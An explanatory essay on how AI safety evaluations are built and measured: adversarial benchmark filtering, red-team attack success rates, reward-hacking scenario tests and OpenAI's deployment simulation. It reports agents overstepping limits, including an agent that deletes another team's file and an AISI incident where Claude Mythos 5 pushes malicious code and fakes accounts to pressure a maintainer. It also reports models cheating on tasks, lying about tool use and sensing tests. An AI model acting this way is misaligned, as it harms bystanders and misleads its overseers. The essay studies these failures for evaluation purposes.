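A fresh run removes the effect of chance failures, but another bias would remain even if each model answered a given question the same way every time. Suppose model A gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and an evaluator makes a hard set from the other 100. A's successor corrects 30 of these mistakes and makes 10 new ones, so it gets 920 questions right. An unrelated model gets only 800 right, but it answers about 80 of the 100 hard questions correctly because its mistakes are independent of A's. On the hard set, the unrelated model beats A's successor by about 80 to 30, despite making two and a half times as many mistakes overall. The set leaves out every question A got right, so it misses about 180 of the unrelated model's 200 mistakes.

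New versions of a model make different mistakes. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each and found that average accuracy was 1.6 percentage points higher for Llama 3.1. Cacioli excluded questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the 454 remaining questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at most a fifth of the time, 163 clearly improved and none clearly worsened. Of the 187 that it had answered correctly at least four-fifths of the time, 105 worsened and none improved. A test set built from Llama 3's mistakes would have shown the improvements but missed these declines. Cacioli attributes only part of this pattern to regression to the mean, because performance fell on physics but rose on the other three subjects.

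### The dispute over Dynabench

Kiela and colleagues created Dynabench when models were outscoring people on standard benchmarks but still failing on simple examples. They argued that for critical systems the worst case matters more than the average, and that people looking for mistakes could keep a benchmark difficult as models improved.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that the standard benchmarks were failing but rejected this remedy. They argued that it rewards developers for models that are different without being better. A developer could gain an advantage by avoiding the target model's training data, so that the new model made different mistakes. Selecting failures can also remove all the test cases for a skill the target model has mastered, and then the test cannot show that a new model lacks that skill.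 Bowman and Dahl wanted larger or harder test sets with carefully checked answers, built without selecting for one model's failures.

Kiela and colleagues had conceded that their method might produce unnatural data, writing, "Yes, that is a real risk." They suggested using several different models as targets, keeping the examples from earlier rounds and testing on ordinary data as well. They also admitted that they could not guarantee the examples would suit future models. Bowman and Dahl saw a place for occasional adversarial competitions alongside frequent conventional tests. The two groups therefore supported both kinds of test and mainly disagreed about which should guide research.

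In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either to fool a model or without a model present. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets but worse on a varied collection of other datasets. The experiment used the questions for training rather than scoring, but the results suggest that people trying to fool a model write unusual questions.

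### Changing the model that selects the questions

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the fairness objection by varying the adversary, the model whose mistakes determine which questions stay. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 adversaries, then scored all 18 models on each filtered set. To filter a dataset, they trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the questions, removed the test questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few easy questions were left.

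Stronger adversaries generally produced harder sets for every model. On one dataset, models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Most scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none exceeded 45% on the questions that remained after filtering with one of the strongest adversaries. Guessing would have given about 33%. The filtered scores were so close together that a few questions could change the ranking, and the order of the models varied with the adversary. Nearly every model fell several places when it was the adversary, and none rose.

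Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in questions written by people. For two rounds of the ANLI dataset, people wrote questions to try to fool a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored at about chance on these questions, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) found a similar dependence in much newer models. It used 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges, some of which models could answer from the options alone. To remove these, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options eight times, in shuffled orders, and dropped every question it got right at least five times. With the question still hidden, Haiku picked the right option for only 20% of the remaining 8,128 items, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 did so for 51.5%. Accuracy also tended to fall more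 after filtering for models whose guesses resembled Haiku's, although that relationship was only moderate once Ovcharov excluded a model that almost always chose the first option.

Other studies suggest that a model can help build a test without much bias in its favor or against it. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system that generates tests of code security, and compares its test set with a second one built using entirely different models. The two sets ranked models very similarly, and neither systematically favored the models that had helped make it. *BenchBench* (2026) reports measurable but usually modest effects when a model answers questions written by a model from the same family. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), which used several models to build a safety test, removing one family barely changed that family's scores. These results are consistent with those of Phang and colleagues,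 because writing a question is different from keeping it only if a particular model fails, and using several models reduces the influence of each. They suggest that the main danger is selecting questions based on a single model's errors.

Readers can check for this danger only if they know which models were used to select the test items. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, removed items that were too easy for models but did not name the models, and it acknowledges that the effect on its rankings is unknown.

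Using several models still does not remove bad questions. Five people had labeled each question in two of Phang and colleagues' datasets, and they agreed less about the questions that remained after filtering with a stronger adversary. Some of these questions may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. If 2% of candidate questions have a wrong answer key, and a model correctly answers 90% of the others, wrong keys will account for about 17% of its apparent mistakes. If the model correctly answers 98% of the others, that share rises to about half. Unless people recheck the answers, a better model will therefore select a set with a larger share of bad questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), reviewers closely examined 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

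### When only hard questions separate models

Even so, ordinary questions can be nearly useless for comparing good models. Suppose 2% of ordinary questions are hard, and two models answer all the rest correctly. One gets 50% of the hard questions right and the other 60%, so their overall scores are 99.0% and 99.2%. On a test of 1,000 hard questions, the difference between them would be about 4.5 standard errors. A representative test would need about 91,000 questions to show it as clearly.

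Bowman and Dahl also wanted harder benchmarks for this reason. They compared an improvement from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%, each of which removes 5% of the errors. They wrote that detecting the second takes two orders of magnitude more data, although the usual standard error formula gives a factor of only about 12. Hard sets are also cheaper to run. *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about rules, cites this advantage for its own hard subset.

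To separate models, the questions must be hard for reasons unrelated to which model is taking the test, such as their topic or the number of steps they require. A question that every model fails cannot separate them, as *SSP-Bench* (2026) notes, so *FUSE* (2026) left out questions with no correct responses when it built a 649-question subset of *Humanity's Last Exam*. Single attempts succeeded on 52.1% of that subset, even though the original filter had admitted only questions that most or all of the earlier models failed. Evaluators have to keep replacing the questions in a hard set, which makes scores from different editions hard to compare.

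### ChatGPT and people in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how often users show signs of crisis, as well as results from deliberately difficult tests. It compares the GPT-5 model that ChatGPT used in August 2025 with an October update. A reply counts as compliant if it meets OpenAI's written standards for that kind of conversation.

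| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Messages showing signs | Compliance on difficult tests, August to October | Reduction in noncompliant replies in actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

The user and message columns estimate how common these situations are, regardless of how well ChatGPT responds to them. These estimates are uncertain, because a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of users without signs of psychosis or mania would produce more false alarms than there are users with such signs. The compliance figures are rates within a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, scored by an automated grader. OpenAI describes the examples as "adversarially selected for high likelihood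 of eliciting undesired responses" and warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic".

The 9% failure rate on the October test applies to unusually difficult conversations. Multiplying it by the 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent gives 135 in every million users each week, but this is not a reliable estimate of how many users ChatGPT fails. Suppose that 5% of the relevant conversations are as difficult as those in the test, and that the model fails in 9% of those and 0.5% of the others. Its overall failure rate would then be about 0.9%, a tenth of the test figure.

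The multiplication also treats users and conversations as the same thing. At a failure rate of 0.9%, someone who has ten such conversations in a week has about a 9% chance of at least one failure, if the failures are independent. The original calculation would then be roughly right, but only by coincidence, and it would still leave out users the detector missed. A noncompliant reply is also not necessarily harmful. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which were undesirable.

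The reductions in actual use are more relevant, but OpenAI does not give the rates before and after. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Estimating how often harm occurs would require a representative sample of real conversations, including some that the detector had not flagged, and a grader that judged harm.

The same reductions do provide a check on the hard tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the mental health and emotional reliance tests are new and that OpenAI built them around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally. Failures fell by about 90% on the mental health test and about 95% on the emotional reliance test, compared with 65% and 80% in actual use. Scores on these new tests rose by 65 and 47 percentage points, while scores on the older tests for disallowed content rose by at most 12.5.

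The update targeted these areas, which could explain much of the difference, but the way OpenAI selected the test cases may also have contributed. OpenAI ran the August model on the new tests retrospectively. If it generated new replies, the August scores don't carry over chance failures from the original ones. The October model would still have had an advantage, because OpenAI had chosen cases where earlier models made mistakes, and a new model's mistakes are likely to be somewhat different.

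## Red teaming and hand-picked scenarios

People who write questions to fool a model on Dynabench are doing a mild form of red teaming. Professional red teams look for harmful behavior instead of wrong answers, and they can change their approach after every reply. They used to mainly describe weaknesses, but many now also report an attack success rate, which companies and researchers use to argue that one model is safer than another or that an update has helped. The rate depends heavily on what the red team counts.

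### One exercise, five rates

Suppose ten people each try to make a chatbot fail in ten scenarios. A scenario is a harmful goal, such as getting the chatbot to reveal another customer's address. Each person makes 20 attempts at each scenario, so the group makes 2,000 attempts in total, and 40 succeed.

| What the red team counts | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |
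| Each person's first attempt at each scenario | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Each person's best of 20 attempts at each scenario | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| People who succeeded at least once | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 6 | 10 | 60% |

All five rates are correct. The first two describe a single try, while the last shows how many of the harmful goals a group of ten persistent people can reach. Extra attempts can raise but never lower the last three counts, so a company could make its chatbot look safer by ending the exercise early.

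The best-of-20 rate also depends on how the successes cluster. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, about 33 of the 100 combinations of person and scenario would include a success. Only 12 do, because some people and scenarios account for most of the successes.

Public competitions show similar gaps. The security company Gray Swan pays people to attack anonymized AI models. One set of results on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website that publishes its safety tests, covers 5.7 million messages that 4,508 people sent to 26 models. Only 2.8% of the messages succeeded, but 26% of the people succeeded at least once. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would succeed at least once 94% of the time. Either most participants gave up early or the successes were concentrated among certain people and models.

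An earlier competition, held with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, produced 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4% per attempt (Gray Swan, 2025). The competition covered 22 models and 44 harmful behaviors, so there were on average about 64 successes for each pairing of model and behavior. Every model could therefore have failed on every behavior, even though the rate per attempt was low.

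### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability of success in some larger population of attacks. To define that probability, a red team has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals it draws from and how often each occurs, what the attackers know and can do, and how it combines repeated attempts. Two success rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability accurately.

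The first condition fails more often than one might expect. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. In one study they examine, Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own attack method and 31% for an established rival. They graded one reply per request for the rival, but for their own method they generated 392 replies per request and graded the one that a scoring program picked as most promising. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time.

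Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the study with 100 harmful requests to see how much the repetition mattered. They drew 49 replies to each request under each of 49 settings that control how a model chooses its words. The chance of success on a single try stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests for which at least one of the 49 tries succeeded varied widely.

The two rates can differ like this because the single-try rate is an average, which doesn't show how success is spread across requests. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, both rates are 20%. If each request succeeds on a fifth of tries, the single-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

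Many attack methods may therefore owe much of their apparent success to repetition. Another study compared 17 methods, counting the best of about 50 attempts, and the most successful method scored 88% on Llama 2, an older model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the study's original requests 50 times each without using any attack method, and 83% succeeded at least once. The two figures come from different graders, so the five-percentage-point gap means little. But most of the other methods scored below 60%.

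Some of those requests were also not harmful. The study counted ten requests about political activities as violations of OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one, be borderline for seven and be plainly acceptable for two. A high success rate on such requests may show only that the model answers reasonable questions.

### Errors by the grader

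A human or automated grader sometimes misses a real failure or flags a harmless reply. If a share α of replies are real failures, and the grader flags a share t of those and a share f of the rest, the failure rate it reports will average tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of replies from each. For one system, the grader catches 76% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless replies, so the reported failure rate is 46%. For the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. Equal accuracy therefore does not ensure a fair comparison. Evaluators can recover each system's true rate if they have separately measured the share of its failures that the grader catches (t) and the share of its harmless replies that the grader wrongly flags (f). They subtract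 f from the reported rate and divide by t − f.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and tests how much the choice of grader matters by applying eight graders to identical model replies. Changing the grader, or the score at which a reply counted as harmful, changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked safer. The experiment used only two models and one collection of requests, so it cannot show how often such reversals happen. The review also found that researchers often took their criteria for success from earlier datasets or grading programs without stating them.

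Red teaming remains just as useful for finding failures. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft note that a red team can supply an "existence proof" of a failure without measuring anything. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's own red team, distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking because benchmarks compare models on harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team can look for new ones in the setting where people will use the product. The team also found that simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, so a red team that tries only sophisticated attacks may miss what real attackers would do.

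### Gray Swan's ranking of agents that cheat

Hand-picked scenarios can also test how AI agents behave when nobody is attacking them. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get credit for a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

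The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each agent attempts every version of a scenario five times. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Among 20 models, scores ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, but its researchers wrote the scenarios themselves instead of sampling them from the work that people give to agents. They keep the scenarios private so that developers cannot train models on them. This protects the comparison between models but doesn't make the scenarios representative of that work. Each of the 25 scenarios counts equally toward the score, however often agents encounter that situation in practice.

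The scores are therefore rates conditional on the chosen scenarios, and the same score can correspond to very different rates of cheating in use. GPT-6.2 Astra could have scored 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. It would then cheat on 10% of a company's tasks if half of them resembled that scenario, but on only about one in 50,000 if one in 10,000 did.

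Some of the differences between agents span many scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to average 62.8%, so a company choosing an agent has good reason to worry about it. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%, is less informative because it could come from as few as two scenarios, and a different set of 25 might have shrunk or reversed it. Running the same scenarios more times would measure each agent's behavior in them more precisely, but would not show how the agents compare on other scenarios.

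In other studies, the measured rate of cheating varies widely with the tasks, the instructions and the denominator. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all runs that ended in a pass or a failure, and 37.1% of the passes. Of the earlier audits of cybersecurity tests, one had found cheating in 0.3% of all records and another in 3.4% of successful ones. Under the paper's strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure, the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

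Measured failure rates also depend on the grader. AISI used an automated monitor to measure cheating in its own tests, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

### From one attack to a measured rate

In July 2026, AISI found a failure it had not been looking for. It was testing how well AI agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, with internet access on and some safety filters off, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

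Even for this one incident, the rate of unsanctioned actions depends on which runs are counted. AISI's *Incident Report* counts such actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) considers only the 43 runs by Mythos 5 and counts them in nine (21%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the second rate is about 11% to 35%. Most of these actions were less serious than the attack on the software project.

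AISI then replayed the attack, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In the original task, the record of the model's work grew too long for it to process at once, so the test software periodically replaced the record with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access made up the result of each action, so the model could not reach anyone real.

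The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, as it had said during the test. They wrote 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. In some replays they added a few of these edits, chosen at random, and in others all 16. In separate runs, they also asked the model whether attacking would be harmful and outside the task.

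With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would be both. But when carrying out the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%). Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

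The replays show that the attack was not a fluke, and because they are new runs, they avoid regression to the mean. However, each one began when Mythos 5 was about to attack, so the 100% rate applies only from that point on. In 34 of its 43 original runs, the model took no unsanctioned action.

To find out whether the problem extended beyond this one situation, the researchers automatically generated 100 varied scenarios. Each gave a model a simulated cybersecurity task with a permitted target, along with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rates were 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, and 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

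Starting from one discovery, AISI thus measured how often each of eight models failed in the same way. The rates depend on the scenarios, including how hard they made an attack. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, so they might attack more often where it is easier. The other five mostly stopped because they reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Some of the newer models also often suspected that the scenarios were tests of their alignment, which may have lowered their rates.

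Nobody knows how often real use puts Mythos 5 in such a situation, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often it attempts attacks in practice. If one agent session in 10,000 resembled these scenarios and the same rate applied, there would be 60 attempted attacks per million sessions. If one in ten million did, there would be 0.06. Estimating that share requires a sample of real sessions, not more simulated runs. Even a good estimate would cover only this kind of situation, and the tests ran without some of the safeguards that protect models in general release.

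### Attackers who adapt

When people attack a system deliberately, even a sample of real sessions may not help much in estimating how often failures will occur. Estimating prevalence requires a target population, but attackers choose what to send according to how the system responds. Suppose 99% of successful attacks on a chatbot exploit one weakness and 1% exploit another. If the company fixes the first, many attackers will try something else, find the second, and succeed almost as often as before. Successful attacks would fall by 99% if attackers kept sending the same messages, as the comparisons of operational and debug testing assumed that users do.

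On this view, a company should estimate how much effort an attacker needs for a first success, measured in attempts, hours or money. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, and half of attackers succeed within about 0.69/p attempts. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, people succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the first success would take an average of about 330 attempts against the most resistant model and nine against the least resistant.

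The average success rate can be a poor guide to how much effort an attacker needs, because real attempts are not independent or equally likely to succeed. If every attacker has a 1% chance on each attempt, about half of them will succeed within 69 attempts. If one attacker in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, the success rate is still 1%, but 99% of attackers will fail however long they try. The second system seems safer unless the successful attacker publishes the method, since others could then copy it and may succeed on their first attempt.

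An evaluator can record effort directly, but needs to include the people who gave up. In the set of Gray Swan results with 4,508 participants, 3,329 never succeeded. Averaging the number of attempts among only the 1,179 who succeeded would understate the effort, because it would leave out people who might have needed more attempts. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a survival study. They count each of these patients as having survived at least that long, and an evaluator can likewise count each unsuccessful attacker as needing more attempts than they made.

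The result still applies only to attackers with similar skill, tools and access. If a red team finds nothing in 1,000 hours, a better-funded group might still find a failure within that time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a related distinction for rare events between gaps in the evidence that more data would close and gaps that would remain.

The objection is convincing for determined attackers, but most failures do not involve them. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a drug dose, or whose agent deletes another team's file, was not searching for a weakness. Much deliberate misuse is also simple, as when somebody makes one harmful request and gives up after a refusal, or copies a message from the internet unchanged. A company can sample all these kinds of use. They change over time, but usually not in response to the company's latest fix, so last month's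 rate is a reasonable guide to next month's.

The AISI incident is one of these accidental failures, since nobody was trying to make Mythos 5 attack a software project. A developer could estimate how often its agents do something similar by sampling their real sessions and checking for actions outside the assigned task.

A company can use a representative sample of last month's conversations to estimate how many determined attacks succeeded, which may help it decide how many people it needs to investigate them. But the sample is little help in predicting what a capable attacker could do next month. If one of a chatbot's 100 million conversations gives somebody crucial help with a weapon, that failure adds only one in 100 million to the prevalence, and a representative sample would almost certainly miss it. The company would learn more about the danger by measuring how long it takes skilled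 people to get the same help.

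## Replaying real conversations before a model is released

A company can sample last month's conversations to estimate how often its current chatbot fails, but a new model has no conversations to sample until people start using it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's solution, called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes real conversations that people had with an older model, removes a reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Because the conversations are a representative sample of recent use, the share of new replies that contain a given failure is a forecast of how often that failure will occur after release.

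The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest. The new model then writes the next reply in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet on the researchers' list, and the researchers add any important ones. They write grading instructions for each failure on the list and freeze them so that nobody can adjust them later to fit the results. A language model applies the instructions, and the share of replies it flags for each failure is the forecast rate. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers apply the same instructions to its real conversations and compare the two rates.

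This last step tests the forecast but not the grader. A grader that misses half of all lies will do so before and after release, so the two rates can agree even though both are too low. The simulation also covers only one reply per conversation, although in real use a bad reply can affect the rest of the conversation. However, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

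The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

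The target population leaves out business accounts, programmers who use OpenAI's models through their own software, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and everyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. None of these conversations could be selected, so the forecasts don't cover them, even though someone who opens a temporary chat to ask about something sensitive may be more likely than most to run into a failure.

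### Two simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two methods that use fewer resources. The first assumes that each failure will be exactly as common with the new model as with the previous one.

The second uses Challenging Prompts, a hard test set that OpenAI reports in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The set contains real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, in nine of the disallowed-content categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the set do not represent ordinary traffic, so the researchers had to convert them. For each category, they fitted the equation log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on the test) + β to the results of the three earlier models, then put in GPT-5.4's test result to estimate its rate in use. The conversion is fragile because it fits two unknown numbers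 to only three data points. The comparison is still useful because companies use scores on hard test sets to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release.

### How good the forecasts were

The simulation was best at predicting the direction of large changes. In the nine categories that both methods cover, the rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where every model passed every prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without that category, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven.

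The advantage disappears for smaller changes. The simulation was right in eight of the other 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in nine, so neither did much better than chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* states in its summary that the simulation predicted trends correctly 92% of the time, but omits that this figure covers only large changes.

The forecasts of actual rates had mixed results. The table shows some of them for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

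| Category | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Estimate from Challenging Prompts | Forecast from simulation | Rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | none | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | none | 127.2 | 322.3 |
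| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | none | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 passed every Challenging Prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, which lowered that estimate to 0.7, although the real rate hardly changed. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It predicted a large drop, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate.

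OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over three releases and 20 categories. The median forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Both figures are less impressive than they sound. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others whichever model people use, so even a crude forecast gets the broad pattern right. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.87 and a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for the simulation. Assuming that the rates would not change gives almost exactly the same two figures.

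The researchers had preregistered a test of this comparison, which scored each forecast by how surprising the actual number of failures would be if the forecast were true. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but had a slightly worse average (p = 0.66), so it did not beat the assumption of no change. A few common failures dominate this average, and excluding fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average.

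The simulation predicted more accurately than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. They had also improved the simulation and revised its forecasts in April, about a month after collecting the GPT-5.4 conversations but before looking at the results. The original forecasts, made before the release, did not beat the assumption of no change either (p = 0.64).

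Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times. But choosing categories this way favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is off by at least 1.5 times in every one of them. Also, nobody knows before the release which rates will change that much.

Before release, a company knows which forecasts differ from the current rate. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from the GPT-5.2 rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the rate was forecast to fall but rose.

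### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations change after the release, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of the real product. To separate these two causes, the researchers reran the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, using prefixes from the model's own real conversations. Apart from chance, any difference between the rates in this rerun and the rates in real use comes from the simulated environment. The difference between the rerun and the original forecast comes from the change in conversations, since the model and the environment are the same in both.

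The two errors multiply:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ rerun) × (rerun ÷ actual rate)

If changing conversations make a forecast half as high as it should be and the environment makes it twice as high, the forecast will be right by accident.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. Chance cannot explain that error, because the forecast corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 replies and the actual rate to about 70.

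Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. An engineering fault is better news than unpredictable user behavior would have been, but it also shows that some failures are sensitive to details unrelated to the conversation. Even a perfectly representative sample can give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product.

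The change in conversations mattered less, perhaps because these releases were fairly similar. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period of the previous model's use, and the latest ones for the GPT-5.4 forecast came from more than a month before its release. They later found that failure rates typically varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, so more recent conversations might have given better forecasts. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions during these periods, which makes the comparison less certain. A release that gave people a new tool could change their requests far more than these releases did.

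### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI had already included early forecasts in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In the GPT-5.5 card, it calls the method experimental and acknowledges "sometimes significant biases in our estimates".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) more cautiously compares simulated rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, with simulated rates for GPT-5.5 instead of its real rates. If the simulation halves both models' rates, the comparison is still correct. This method would have removed one of the false reassurances about GPT-5.4, since the simulated rate of harassment barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (37.6 to 36.5 per 100,000). The method does not help when the simulated environment distorts one model's behavior more than the other's.

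OpenAI also measured the environment error before the release by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar misbehavior. Chance could explain most of the errors in the first group but could not explain several in the second.

The simulation and the hard tests showed different problems in GPT-5.6 Sol. On Challenging Prompts, its failure rate rose from 20% to 29% for gore and stayed at about 5% for sexual content. In the simulation, sexual content rose 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad replies about mental health fell by about 40%. These were the only significant changes in disallowed content. OpenAI counted a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing many categories at once. With ten categories and no real changes, that standard would produce about one significant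 result on average.

The card does not check the forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had changed the simulation so much since making them that it considered a fair comparison impossible, and it promised to prioritize such checks in future. Every improvement to the method creates this problem, which OpenAI could avoid by keeping the old version running until it has scored the old forecasts.

### When a model can tell it is being tested

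A model is also less likely to detect that it is being tested when researchers replay real conversations than when they write test scenarios. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from real use or from a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that its alignment was being tested, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for any reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor it. The table gives some of their results.

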